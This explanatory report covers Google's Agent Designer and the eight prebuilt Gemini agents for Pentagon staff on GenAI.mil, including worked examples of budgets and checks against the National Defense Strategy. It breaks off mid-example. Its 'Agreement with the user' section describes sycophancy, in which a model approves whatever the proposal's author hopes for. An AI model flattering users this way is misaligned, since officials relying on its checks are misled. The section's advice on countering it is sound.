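# Google's Agent Designer and the eight prebuilt Gemini agents for Pentagon staff

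## What did Google release to the Pentagon in March 2026?

On March 10, 2026, Google and the United States Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets the department's staff build AI agents. These are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks under standing instructions. Users describe the agent in ordinary language and need no programming skills. Staff could also pick from a small set of prebuilt agents. The tool and the prebuilt agents run on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request), and are for unclassified work.

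### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Gemini is the name of Google's family of AI models and its chatbot. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, presented the platform at a conference that day. He promised AI on the desktops of 3 million employees, service members and contractors by the end of the week, as DefenseScoop reported in *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025).

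When a pop-up invited several Pentagon employees to try the new tool, a few suspected a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the tool was real. Hegseth told staff that he expected all of them to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately.

To open the site, a person needs a common access card (the department's standard identity card) and a connection to its nonclassified network. The three million figure is therefore the number of people who could use the site. Fewer do, though a Pentagon official said it had more than two million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

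The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the platform and is responsible for bringing data and AI tools into use at the Pentagon. Its initials, CDAO, are also its head's title. The office had signed a contract with Google worth up to $200 million, which Kelly (2025) announced in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, and by December it also had contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It later set up a GenAI.mil Task Force, which works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to fit AI into their procedures, as Collins (2026) describes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*.

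Of those four suppliers, only Google had a product on the site in March. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, while a dispute with the Pentagon kept Anthropic's Claude out. The agents released on March 10 were built on Gemini because the platform had no other model.

### Gemini for Government

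An ordinary chatbot answers from what its model learned in training and from whatever the user types or uploads. Gemini for Government is a package built around such a chatbot. When it announced the deal with the CDAO, Google Cloud (2025) said the package included its models, a search function for an organization's own material, tools for agents, and a cloud secure enough for the department's sensitive unclassified data. Most of the suggested uses were clerical: summarizing policy handbooks, writing compliance checklists, and extracting key terms from a statement of work. Google also suggested one less clerical use, risk assessments for operational planning.

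Two of the additions are meant to make answers more accurate. With retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages that match the user's request and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model can draw on them and rely less on what it learned in training. Grounding against Google Search does much the same with web pages. The Department of War wrote in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that these features make the output reliable and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination, in which a model confidently makes things up, but it gave no measurements to support this. Users of the site see a reminder to double-check everything the tool produces, as Lopez noted, and following it is safer than relying on the department's claim.

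Staff may enter controlled unclassified information (CUI) because the department approved the platform for it and for Impact Level 5. Google Cloud promised that the department's data would never train Google's public models.

CUI stands for controlled unclassified information. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that the government creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. CUI is more restricted than public information but is not classified.

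The department assigns Impact Levels to cloud services according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which evaluates the services, defines the levels in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*: Level 2 is for material cleared for public release, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information (CUI), Level 5 for CUI and national security systems, and Level 6 for classified information up to secret. CUI belongs at Level 5 if its owner, a law or a regulation requires stronger protection, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024).

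Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the top grade for unclassified data. It covers the security of the hosting, not whether a model summarizes a contract correctly.

### What an agent is

Kelly, the Google vice president who had announced the 2025 contract, said one use for an agent was drafting read-aheads, the briefing papers people get before a meeting. This task shows how an agent differs from a chatbot. Suppose an officer prepares a read-ahead every month. With a chatbot, she uploads the agenda and the last minutes and asks for a one-page summary. If she also wants the unfinished action items, she asks again. The next month, she has to type it all again or find the old prompt.

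With an agent, she writes the routine down once, telling the agent to read the papers, find the decisions still open, list who owes what, and set it all out in the office's usual format. She may also attach a template. Each month she supplies the new papers and the agent works through the steps. If she shares the agent, a colleague can run the same routine without having to write it. The underlying model may be the same in both cases, but an agent adds standing instructions and sometimes files, tools or a schedule.

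Descriptions of how much these agents do alone varied from the first day. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) described them as able to work independently on tasks a user sets. 9to5Google's *Google expands Gemini DoD partnership with Gem-like agents for unclassified projects* compared them more modestly to "Gems", customized versions of Google's consumer chatbot that people save for repeated use. Google's own published examples all involve drafting and planning, which is closer to what a Gem does than to independent work.

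### The announcements of March 10

Accounts of the release differ by source. The number of prebuilt agents, eight, became the best-known detail but does not appear in either official announcement.

Google announced Agent Designer in a blog post, Kelly (2026), *Gemini for Government*. The post describes it as a new feature within Gemini for Government and a "no-/low-code" platform, meaning that users write little or no program code. Kelly's examples are all office work: read-aheads, action items from team calls, submissions for employee awards, and breaking a large project into a checklist with timelines. Kelly writes only about agents that staff would build for themselves and does not mention any prebuilt ones.

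The Pentagon's technology office also posted a notice on social media, the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, with more ambitious examples. In these, operators generate after-action reports (written reviews of an exercise or operation), analysts turn CUI images into memos, and comptrollers, who manage budgets, build apps to analyze financial data. The office added that custom agents can take in various data sources and that staff can share the agents with their teams. It also mentioned "several" prebuilt agents but did not name them or say how many there were.

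DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own 'custom AI assistants'* reported the launch the same day, working from that notice. The article also addresses a question the office left out, whether Agent Designer would also work with the OpenAI and xAI products then on their way to the platform. On the prebuilt agents, it only repeats the notice, so it doesn't independently confirm those details.

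The number eight comes from a third line of reporting, which began with Bloomberg's interview with Michael. He said Google's agents would go to the whole workforce to automate routine jobs, starting on unclassified networks. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that there were eight prebuilt agents, for tasks such as summarizing meeting notes, building budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defense strategy. The article's next sentence is about Kelly's post and the custom agents, so a reader could easily think Google had announced the eight agents in that post. 9to5Google likewise combined Kelly's post with Michael's remarks and wrote that the tool would launch with eight agents ready to use.

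The count of eight comes from one line of press coverage, but there is little reason to doubt it, since the coverage began with an interview with the responsible official and eight is consistent with "several". The headlines put the emphasis in the wrong place, though. Google mostly delivered the means of making agents, while Bloomberg's title suggests it was delivering finished ones.

### Two questions of naming

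The tool is called Agent Designer. Kelly, the technology office and DefenseScoop all used that name on the first day, and Google had not changed it by November 2026, when it sponsored Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. The press also used "agent builder" and, in 9to5Google, "simple AI builder", which are fair descriptions but were never the tool's name.

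"DoW" in Google's posts, "DOD" in the trade press and "the Pentagon" all refer to the same department. An executive order that President Trump signed on September 5, 2025, *Restoring the United States Department of War* (Federal Register, 2025), permits "Department of War" as a secondary title in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. "Department of Defense" stays in force wherever a statute uses it until Congress changes the law. The House voted for the change on July 22, 2026, in a defense bill that passed by 216 votes to 212, as Freking (2026) reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*. A Senate committee approved similar wording, but the bill had not become law by late October, when the Pentagon's chief spokesman was still urging Congress to pass the change, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell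 Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law*.

### What staff already had

By March the chatbot was three months old. In his December email, Hegseth had said it could help with writing documents, answering questions, formatting and "deep research", in which the model gathers material on a subject and writes it up. When someone asked the chatbot how it would help the department, its answer also included analyzing satellite images and checking computer code for security flaws, though a chatbot's account of its own abilities is weak evidence of them. According to Kelly, people were actually using it to draft white papers and acquisition documents, summarize data-heavy files and prepare briefing materials for leaders.

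On the day GenAI.mil opened, the department had already credited Gemini for Government with "intelligent agentic workflows." Agent Designer added a way for ordinary users to create these workflows, save them and share them with colleagues. Kelly announced no new model or higher security level, and staff reached the tool through the Gemini product they already had.

The prebuilt agents may not have been new on March 10. The technology office wrote that they were "already available in Gemini", which could mean that they went live with Agent Designer that morning or had been there for some time. 9to5Google treated them as part of the launch.

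## What do the eight prebuilt agents do?

According to press reports, the eight prebuilt agents' tasks include summarizing meeting notes, building budgets, and checking proposed actions against the National Defense Strategy, the Defense Department's public statement of its priorities. Neither Google nor the department has published a list of the eight agents. If each of these three tasks has its own agent, the public doesn't know what the other five do.

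The three tasks, like the number eight, come from coverage that began with Bloomberg's interview with Emil Michael. Engadget presented them as examples ("tasks like"), but the news site Parameter wrote that the agents' capabilities "span" the three, which makes the list look complete. Both articles appear to draw on the same interview, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

It is also unclear who made the agents. Bloomberg called them Google's, but Google's documentation suggests that at least some were made specifically for the Pentagon. GenAI.mil's AI platforms include Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. Google Cloud's *Browse agents with Agent Gallery* describes a gallery with separate headings for agents made by Google, by the user's organization and by the user. Google Cloud's overview of agent types lists only two made by Google: Core Assistant, which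 answers when the user hasn't chosen another agent, and Deep Research, which explores a topic in depth. Neither is a budget or strategy tool, so Google or the CDAO probably made the budget and strategy agents for the department. However, the documentation covers the commercial product, and the Pentagon's version may differ.

### Other agents on the platform

By mid-April 2026, staff had built more than 103,000 agents of their own, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*. An unnamed Pentagon official told the outlet that some of the most popular agents on the system drafted after-action reports and staff estimates, but didn't say who had made them. Some of the eight prebuilt agents may be among them, since an agent every user can open from the first day could easily become popular, but no public information confirms this.

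An after-action report covers what the unit planned, what happened, why the two differed and what to change next time. An agent can sort participants' notes into that order and put them in the standard format. It is less reliable at explaining why events differed from the plan, because the reasons may not be in anyone's notes.

Before an operation, officers responsible for areas such as personnel, intelligence and supply each prepare a staff estimate, which assesses whether a plan would work from their side and what it would require. A supply officer might compare the fuel a convoy would burn with the fuel on hand. To draft the estimate, an agent has to find the right quantities, calculate the requirement and explain what a shortage would mean for the plan. A mistake in a staff estimate can do more harm than one in an after-action report, because a commander may act on the number. The official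 stressed that the agents only draft these documents and that a person is supposed to review them.

Breaking Defense also said that agents that write reports on images or analyze financial data were already available, and cited the department's launch notice as its source for the image agents. But the notice gave both as examples of what staff could do with Agent Designer, so they don't belong on a list of the eight prebuilt agents.

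The evidence that the CDAO later published its own agents is weak. It comes from a conference talk by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, which DefenseScoop covered in April in *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The article paraphrases Glassman as saying that the office had started releasing agents developed with the technology, then quotes him as saying that two weeks later there were 100,000 agents "built in that". He may have meant the release of Agent Designer, since ordinary users built most of the 100,000. The article doesn't name any CDAO agents.

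On June 26, 2026, the CDAO (2026) closed the separate application for GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, and gave users a trial version of the search through GenAI.mil. It expected to release the full version later that summer. The office called this a policy search capability and did not present it as an agent.

Other agents serve particular units. Collins reported that the GenAI.mil Task Force has deployed some at Fort Bragg. *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes three agents that an Army contracting brigade at Fort Hood has used since April 8. One prepares market research reports, another drafts performance work statements, which set out what a contractor must do, and the third reviews those statements. The brigade's contract specialists get these agents ready to use, like the eight,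 but they were built locally, and Rodriguez does not connect them with the March release.

### Do any of the eight help plan operations?

Parameter wrote that "certain agents" help with planning and estimating resources for military operations. The sentence directly follows its description of the eight agents, so it seems to be about them, but Parameter doesn't specify which ones or cite a source. Its only practical example is a team at Fort Bragg that used the AI portal to develop a scenario for a military exercise, with no indication that the team used an agent.

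The claim is plausible for the platform as a whole. Google had already suggested using Gemini for Government for risk assessments in operational planning, and an agent that drafts staff estimates helps estimate resources. But the evidence doesn't show that any of the eight prebuilt agents was made for this. The strategy-checking agent comes closest, but comparing a proposal with a policy document is different from estimating how many trucks the proposal needs.

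The network also limits what a planning agent can do. Plans for real operations usually depend on classified facts, which staff may not enter on GenAI.mil. In *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, Olness (2026), a program manager in the department's standardization office, warned that quickly cross-referencing unclassified requirements with unclassified deployment data could produce a classified picture. Olness was describing links to the War Data Platform (WDP), the department's central store of data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness, but the same caution applies to an officer who pastes figures from several units into a staff estimate. Exercises and routine support work are safer uses for an unclassified agent.

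### Summarizing meeting notes

Neither Google nor the department has explained how the meeting-notes agent works, but most of the steps can be inferred from the task. The user supplies notes or a transcript. The model has to separate decisions from suggestions, identify who agreed to do what and by when, and leave out the rest. It then produces a short summary, which would normally include a list of tasks.

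As an illustration with invented details, suppose a unit meets to plan a five-day course. The notes contain four points:

- The course will take 24 students instead of 18.
- Sergeant Ruiz will reserve four vans by May 14.
- Someone suggests moving the start from June 3 to June 10, and the group puts off the question for a week.
- Captain Lee will look into a larger classroom but gives no date.

A correct summary would list one decision (24 students), two tasks (the vans by May 14, and the classroom with no deadline) and one open question (the start date). A faulty summary could read just as smoothly but list June 10 as the start date, or give Lee Ruiz's deadline. Every name and date in it would appear in the notes, so the reviewer has to read the sentence around each one rather than just search for it.

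If the summary leaves out the classroom, comparing each of its lines with the notes won't reveal the omission. The reviewer has to start from the notes and check whether everything important made it into the summary. If the note-taker missed something, only a person who was at the meeting can add it.

### Building budgets

A budget agent has to extract figures and calculate with them. The user might give it the number of participants, the dates, price lists, supplier quotes and last year's budget. The model must find each item's price and work out whether it is per person, per night or for the whole event. It then multiplies, adds up the rows and sorts them into the categories the office uses. The output is a table, perhaps with a written justification. Whether the prebuilt agent can look up prices in the department's own systems isn't public.

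Here is an invented budget for the same course, with mistakes of the kind a reviewer should look for:

| Item | Calculation | Amount | Price in the user's documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodging | 24 people × 4 nights × $110 | $10,560 | Yes |
| Meals | 24 people × 5 days × $60 | $7,200 | Yes |
| Vans | 4 vans × 5 days × $85 | $1,700 | Yes |
| Fuel | None shown | $600 | No |
| **Total shown** | | **$21,060** | |

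The four rows add up to $20,060, so the total is $1,000 too high. Anyone who copies the amounts into a spreadsheet will find that error, but not that the model invented the $600 for fuel. The three costs based on prices add up to $19,460, so the budget is $1,600 too high in all.

The fuel row is hard to spot because it is reasonable. Vans need fuel, and the planner may have forgotten to include it. The reviewer should find a real price or mark the amount as an assumption, rather than simply delete the row.

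A misread input can be worse. The course lasts five days but needs only four nights of lodging. If the model counts five nights, lodging rises by $2,640 to $13,200 even though the arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer has to check the quantities as well as the prices and the sum.

Current models rarely get a sum this short wrong, especially when they can run a small program to do the arithmetic. Invented or misread inputs are the greater concern, because better arithmetic doesn't correct them. Neither Google nor the department has published an error rate for the budget agent or the meeting-notes agent. Any such figure would need regular updating, since the models change. In April 2026, for example, the platform added Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Google's most advanced commercial model, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

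The department does offer warnings. Michael told users to review the output at the end for hallucinations, Parameter reported. Olness considered false correlations more dangerous than made-up text. His example was an AI that attributes a part's failures to a military standard when the real cause is a supply chain problem. A budget note could contain the same kind of error even if all its numbers were right. For example, it could attribute a rise in lodging costs to the course growing from 18 to 24 students when most of the increase came from a higher room rate.

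Olness advised checking the passages the AI cites in a document and searching the original for missing context. For data, he advised going back to the raw source and having a colleague review any analysis before someone used it to change a requirement or judge a contractor. His advice was for engineers who work with technical standards, but it also suits budgets well. Doing these checks reduces any time the agent saves.

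### What an agent adds to a good prompt

A prebuilt agent comes with written instructions that are the same for every user. Someone who gives the underlying model equally good instructions, with the same files and tools, should get a result of about the same quality.

An agent saves users from putting together most of its contents by hand, as Olness did when he started creating his briefing. In the prompt he used, shown on a backup slide, he told the AI to read two files about him and his organization, follow the instructions in a third file, and ask any questions before it began.

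The benefit is larger when many people need the same answer. At an Air Force workshop in July, instructors showed how to base an agent on a single official document, such as the rules on dress and appearance. Without such an agent, a supervisor may interpret the rules differently from a neighboring squadron, according to Highland, in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. An agent tied to the document would "ideally" give everyone the same answer and cite its source, though a model can misread a document it is given.

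A mistake in shared instructions also affects more people than a bad prompt, which usually affects only the person who typed it. If the dress rules change and nobody replaces the file, the agent will give every squadron the same outdated answer.

General instructions may also not fit each office's needs exactly. Rodriguez explained that the contracting brigade addressed this by sharing its instructions with other Army contracting organizations, which could adapt them to their own templates. If an office uses unusual budget categories or rates, someone using a general budget agent has to add those details each time or build a custom agent. Meeting notes vary less between offices. For someone who already writes good prompts, the main benefit of a prebuilt agent is not having to find or retype them.

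## What does it mean to check a proposed action against the National Defense Strategy?

Checking a proposed action against the National Defense Strategy means finding the passages that bear on it and judging whether the action fits them. According to Engadget, one of the eight prebuilt agents for Pentagon staff does this. Neither Google nor the Defense Department has published the agent's design, its instructions or any test of its accuracy. But the strategy is public, and the agent probably follows some form of the general method for checking a proposal against a text with a language model.

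### The strategy

When the agents came out in March 2026, the strategy in force was the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026). Hegseth had issued it on January 23, less than seven weeks earlier. Without title pages and blanks, the main text runs to 19 pages, photographs included. It has four priorities, in this order:

1. Defend the US homeland. This covers border security, missile defense, nuclear forces and cyber defense, as well as action against drug traffickers and access to places such as Greenland and the Panama Canal.
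2. Deter China. The main means is a "denial defense", one strong enough that an attack would fail, along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.
3. Shift more of the burden to allies, who should take primary responsibility for defense in Europe, the Middle East and the Korean Peninsula, with limited American support.
4. Expand the defense industry so that it can supply American forces and help arm allies.

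The strategy is much less specific than a plan. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found few numbers in the strategy beyond one chart and some defense spending targets, and concluded that it is "not an implementation document". The reviews the Pentagon published before 2018 averaged 86 pages, compared with 18 for the strategies since.

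A reader also can't work out a priority's share of resources from its rank in the strategy. Homeland defense ranks first, yet CSIS estimated that homeland missions had taken less than 1 percent of available troops. The Caribbean campaign, which serves the same priority, had taken about 38 percent of the naval strength then at sea.

More detail may exist in a classified version. The law behind the strategy, the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense*, requires classified and unclassified versions and, in its 2024 wording, doesn't allow the unclassified one to be a summary. CSIS nevertheless describes the public text as a summary of a longer document, but says it is unclear whether this administration has produced a more detailed classified version. If it has, an agent on an unclassified network can't use it, which would be a real handicap. Most budget proposals are trade-offs, and according to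 CSIS, Congress wanted a classified version because the public ones had failed to spell trade-offs out.

### Why proposals have to fit

In the memo that opens the strategy, Hegseth orders every part of the department to adhere to it. The strategy also shapes the budget. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary issues a strategy every four years, or as soon as possible after taking office following a presidential election. Each year the secretary must also issue Defense Planning Guidance, which sets goals and spending limits for the department's program and budget recommendations and must cover the forces, equipment and people that the strategy requires. An office that wants money therefore has good reason to show which priority its request serves.

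A small change within one office's budget may never need such a justification. A large request can match the strategy and still conflict with that year's planning guidance, which is more detailed and changes every year. Press reports mention only the strategy as the text the prebuilt agent uses.

### How a language model can make the check

The first step is to give the model the strategy's text. Training data from before January 2026 covers only earlier strategies, which ranked threats differently. According to CSIS, the 2018 strategy gave China and Russia equal emphasis, and the 2022 strategy treated Russia as an "acute threat". In 2026 the department considers Russia "persistent but manageable" and mainly Europe's responsibility. Without the current text, a model could approve a project in Europe because it fits a strategy no longer in force.

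The software can give the model the whole strategy, or search for relevant passages and supply only those. The strategy's nineteen pages fit easily into the input of a current model, so the whole text is the better choice. A search for "Europe" and "training" would probably find the passages on NATO, but it could easily miss the statement on page 8 that lesser threats "must not be ignored", which names no region.

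Next, the model splits the proposal into parts, such as what would change, where, and who would gain or lose. For each part, it looks for passages that support the change and passages that conflict with it. Finally, it writes a verdict and quotes each passage with its page number so that a person can look it up.

Invented quotations are easy to catch by searching the document. It takes longer to notice that a genuine quotation doesn't support the verdict. As with meeting notes, omissions are the hardest errors to spot, such as when the agent leaves out a passage that weighs against its verdict.

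The agent has to check the action against the strategy itself, because even an expert's summary can change the verdict. *The US National Defense Strategy*, Arts's commentary for the German Marshall Fund, says the strategy gives allies primary responsibility for defending Europe and the Indo-Pacific. This is true of Europe and the Korean Peninsula, but along the First Island Chain the department promises to build and sustain the defense itself while urging allies to do more. An agent that relied on the summary could wrongly object to spending on American forces there.

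### A worked example

Suppose a training office has $3 million for exercises in Europe next year and proposes moving $1 million of it to exercises in the Indo-Pacific. The passages below come from the actual strategy, which contains nothing about training funds, so the agent has to work from broader statements.

On page 10, the Department of War commits to "prioritize defending the U.S. Homeland and deterring China" while staying engaged in Europe, which favors the transfer. On page 19, it promises to help allies take on more of their own defense, including by "working closely to bolster their forces' readiness for key missions". This counts against the transfer if allied forces use the European exercises to prepare.

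The verdict therefore depends on facts that aren't in the strategy:

| If... | Then... |
|---|---|
| the European exercises train only American troops | the transfer fits well, since Europe ranks below China and allied readiness doesn't suffer |
| the European exercises prepare allied units to take over work from American troops | the transfer may conflict with page 19 |
| the Pacific exercises practice defending the First Island Chain | page 18, on the denial defense, supports the transfer |
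| the Pacific exercises are about deterring North Korea | the case is weaker, since page 20 gives South Korea primary responsibility for that |

A useful verdict would be that the transfer follows the order of priorities but may conflict with the promise on allied readiness, depending on who trains at the European exercises, and that the strategy sets no amount for either region. If the agent answered only "consistent", the planner wouldn't know what to find out next.

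This tension is in the strategy itself, so better software wouldn't remove it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who argues that the strategy ranks threats but implies that the United States can deal with the greater and lesser ones at the same time. The expert also warns against relying on allies without specifying what happens if they invest too little. If European allies were behind on their commitments, that might be a reason to keep training them or to stop subsidizing them, and the strategy doesn't settle which.

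### Mention, consistency and wisdom

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the strategy mentions a subject, whether a proposal is consistent with the strategy, and whether the proposal is wise.

An agent can quickly find out whether the strategy mentions something, and a person can confirm the answer with a word search, but this is little help in deciding whether a proposed action fits the strategy. CSIS noted that the strategy never mentions Taiwan, although it is hard to imagine defending the First Island Chain without considering Taiwan. A proposal about the island's defense would fit the second priority even though a word search for "Taiwan" would find nothing. Likewise, the transfer isn't improper just because the strategy has no passage on training funds.

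Deciding whether a proposed action is consistent with the National Defense Strategy takes judgment. An agent can help by collecting the passages that support the action and those that conflict with it, and by identifying the facts that would decide between them. The strategy is so broad that most proposals will be consistent with some part of it, so finding that a proposal is consistent doesn't mean much. The agent is probably more useful for finding conflicts the planner has overlooked.

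Whether the transfer is wise depends mostly on facts that aren't in the strategy. The office may owe fees for canceling an exercise. The Pacific exercises may have no room for more troops, or the units in Europe may have no other chance to train that year. If the planner supplies such facts, the model can organize them and suggest others to look into. It can't determine from the strategy which exercise would do more good per dollar, and a human official is still responsible for the decision.

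### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a particular risk in a strategy check because the person asking has often written the proposal and hopes for a yes. The agent can quote page 10 to a planner who asks how the transfer supports the strategy, and page 19 to a colleague in Europe who asks why the transfer is a mistake. Each answer could be accurate and well cited without being a fair check.

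It helps to ask for the strongest passages for and against the proposal before asking for a verdict. The planner can also start a new chat and submit the opposite proposal, in this case moving $1 million from the Pacific to Europe. If the agent approves both without reservations, its approval is very weak evidence that either one fits the strategy. The prebuilt agent's instructions may already tell it to look for conflicts, but users can't count on that.

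### Speed, citations and reach

The agent can compare a proposal with the strategy's 19 pages far faster than a person can read them, and its citations give a reviewer a place to start. Many people who write proposals have probably never read the full strategy. For them, an imperfect check is better than none, as long as they look up the cited passages.

But someone who reviews proposals every week will soon know the strategy's 19 pages well. The gain should be larger when there are too many rules for anyone to know. Such rules matter in the example too, because whether the office may move the $1 million depends on budget law and financial regulations, which the strategy doesn't cover.

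GAMECHANGER, the CDAO's policy search engine, helps staff find such rules. The Brookings case study *GAMECHANGER* traces the project to Jacqueline Tame, a defense employee frustrated by how confusion over policy slowed the planning of counterterrorism missions. People in the field had to send questions to distant lawyers who lacked the facts. Tame wanted a tool that would also take the details of a mission and identify which actions the rules allowed.

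After Tame moved to a more senior job, the team built "a DOD policy Google" instead. It went live in May 2020 and finds documents and shows which others they refer to. In a fact sheet, the CDAO (2024) also advertised tools for finding gaps, duplication and conflicts. But according to Brookings, users still had to summarize and reconcile the policies themselves.

The strategy-checking agent is closer to Tame's original idea because it assesses a proposed action, but it checks that action against a strategy instead of a directive. A wrong answer about a directive can lead someone to break a rule, since a directive may forbid something outright. A strategy mostly ranks goals, so a wrong answer about it is more likely to produce a poor argument for a budget request.

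In June 2026, the CDAO announced GAMECHANGER's move to GenAI.mil. Cameron Stanley, the office's head, said the move would make the search available to all employees and help it reach new users. Three days later, the CDAO announced that the documents went first into Gemini Enterprise.

The move puts the collection on a platform with generative models, which can summarize a rule, compare it with another and apply it to a case. In principle, a planner could now ask about the strategy's priorities and the rules on moving funds in one place. The CDAO's announcements don't mention the strategy-checking agent, so it is unclear whether that agent can search the collection.

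Estimates of the time saved are rough. One GAMECHANGER user told Brookings that an officer responsible for 42 personnel policies might take three hours to confirm references by hand and ten minutes with the tool, which is plausible for a search task. A member of the development team estimated that reviewing a single policy takes about 1,400 hours because more than 50 organizations each spend seven hours on it. But 50 reviews of seven hours total 350 hours, and it would take 200 organizations to reach 1,400. A search tool can also save only part of the time spent on reviews. The CDAO gives no measurements to support its claim that GAMECHANGER often cuts research "from months down to hours."

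Brookings also warned that general chat tools are not tuned for the department's policy language, which makes them more likely to misread it. Tame explained that the policies "are not written in English". The collection's developers had to persuade offices to share their documents. They got access to 53 sources, but Brookings found that some relevant policies were still missing. An agent may find no rule against the $1 million transfer only because the rule is missing from the collection, so the planner should still ask the budget office before moving the money.

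## How does a member of staff build an agent in plain language?

A member of staff describes the task to Agent Designer in ordinary sentences, and the tool drafts an agent with a name, written instructions and a few settings. The user then tests, corrects and saves the draft. The description should be precise, because the tool may fill in missing details incorrectly.

The fullest public instructions are Google's for Gemini Enterprise, its commercial product, which also includes Agent Designer. Accounts from Pentagon staff confirm the main steps on GenAI.mil, but not every feature.

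### From a sentence to a draft

Agent Designer's screen has two parts, as Google Cloud described it in April 2026. In the chat pane, the user tells the tool what to build or change. The designer pane shows the agent under three tabs. The user can see the agent as a diagram and open its settings in Flow, set times for it to run in Schedule, and test it in a chat window in Preview.

According to Google Cloud's instructions, the user clicks "Create agent", types a description, attaches any reference files and submits them. A draft of the agent appears with a live preview. The user can ask for changes in the chat pane or edit the settings by hand, and then clicks "Create" to start using the agent.

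Users can also skip the description, in which case the tool opens a blank agent named "My Agent". This suits people who have already written their instructions. Many users will probably combine the two methods, starting with a description and then editing the result. Both are available on GenAI.mil. Olness told standards engineers in August that they could go through a guided question-and-answer session with the tool or "take more control" and build the agent themselves.

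### The settings

Whichever way the user starts, the agent ends up with the same fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Name | The agent's name |
| Description | A short summary of its purpose |
| Instructions | Its goals, its tasks and the rules it should follow |
| Model | The Gemini model that does the work |
| Data and tools | Links to other systems, such as email or a file store |
| Knowledge | Reference files that stay with the agent |
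| Starter prompts | Sample requests that show users how to begin, up to three at a time |

The instructions matter most because they distinguish one agent from another. For the model, Google Cloud recommends the faster Flash versions of Gemini for quick lookups and everyday conversation, and the Pro versions for complex reasoning or combining several documents. Under "Data and tools", users can choose only systems that an administrator has connected.

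The commercial product loads all of an agent's knowledge files into the model's input every time the user sends a message, up to a combined limit of 800,000 tokens. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads, and the limit is roughly 600,000 English words. For large collections and for documents of more than 100 pages, Google Cloud advises connecting a searchable data store instead.

GenAI.mil may handle files differently. Olness described document uploads there as a form of retrieval-augmented generation, so the model gets only the passages a search finds. If custom agents work that way too, an agent can miss a rule in its own files because the search didn't find it. A builder can test for this by asking about a detail deep in a long document.

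### Single-step and multi-step agents

Google distinguishes single-step agents from multi-step agents. A single-step agent works without help from other agents, but it can still carry out several steps, such as reading three papers, comparing them and writing a summary. In a multi-step agent, a main agent passes parts of the task to subagents, each with its own instructions, and coordinates their work.

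Users can add subagents in the Flow diagram or by asking for them. In Google's tutorial *Create no code agents with Gemini Enterprise*, the user requests an agent that plans supplies and logistics for a marathon, and then types "add sub-agents as needed". Google warns that the user may have to confirm before the tool adds any. The user tests the agent by asking for the supplies for a race with 10,000 runners in Las Vegas in April. The test ends when an answer arrives, so it shows that the agent runs but not that its supply estimates are correct.

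Subagents are useful when parts of a job need different rules, or when the full instructions have grown too long to manage. But the main agent can pick the wrong subagent, or one subagent may lack a fact that another one has. Google Cloud advises people to start with a basic agent and add to it once it works reliably, which is sensible for most office tasks.

### Writing the description

Google Cloud uses sales emails as an example of how to write a good description. "Create an agent for sales emails" is too vague. A better version specifies the purpose of the emails (following up with new customers), where to find information about each customer's company, and what to suggest to them. Google Cloud also recommends setting limits, such as a professional tone, no more than three paragraphs and no personal information about the client.

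Another suggestion is to have Gemini ask questions, but Google's examples don't clearly separate two ways of doing this. The tool can ask questions while building the agent, such as which format the user prefers, and write the answers into the instructions, or the finished agent can ask questions each time someone uses it, such as which customers have priority that week. Users should specify which they want. Otherwise, the agent may keep asking about a fixed format or fail to ask about details that change with each use.

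### An example: the monthly read-ahead

Kelly suggested writing read-aheads as one of the tasks for the Pentagon's agents. Suppose an officer writes one each month for a meeting about vehicle maintenance. The details below are invented, but the steps follow Google's instructions.

Her first attempt is "Create an agent for meeting read-aheads." The tool can draft something from this, but it has to guess who will read the paper, how long it should be and what to do if information is missing. So she tries again:

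> Create an agent that drafts a one-page read-ahead for our monthly maintenance meeting. The reader is the commander, who has five minutes. Each month I will attach the agenda, the last minutes and the new slides. Start with the decisions the commander has to make. Then list open action items with owner and due date, and give two sentences of background on each agenda item. Use only the attached papers. If an owner or date is missing, write "not stated". Before you build the agent, ask me about anything that is unclear.

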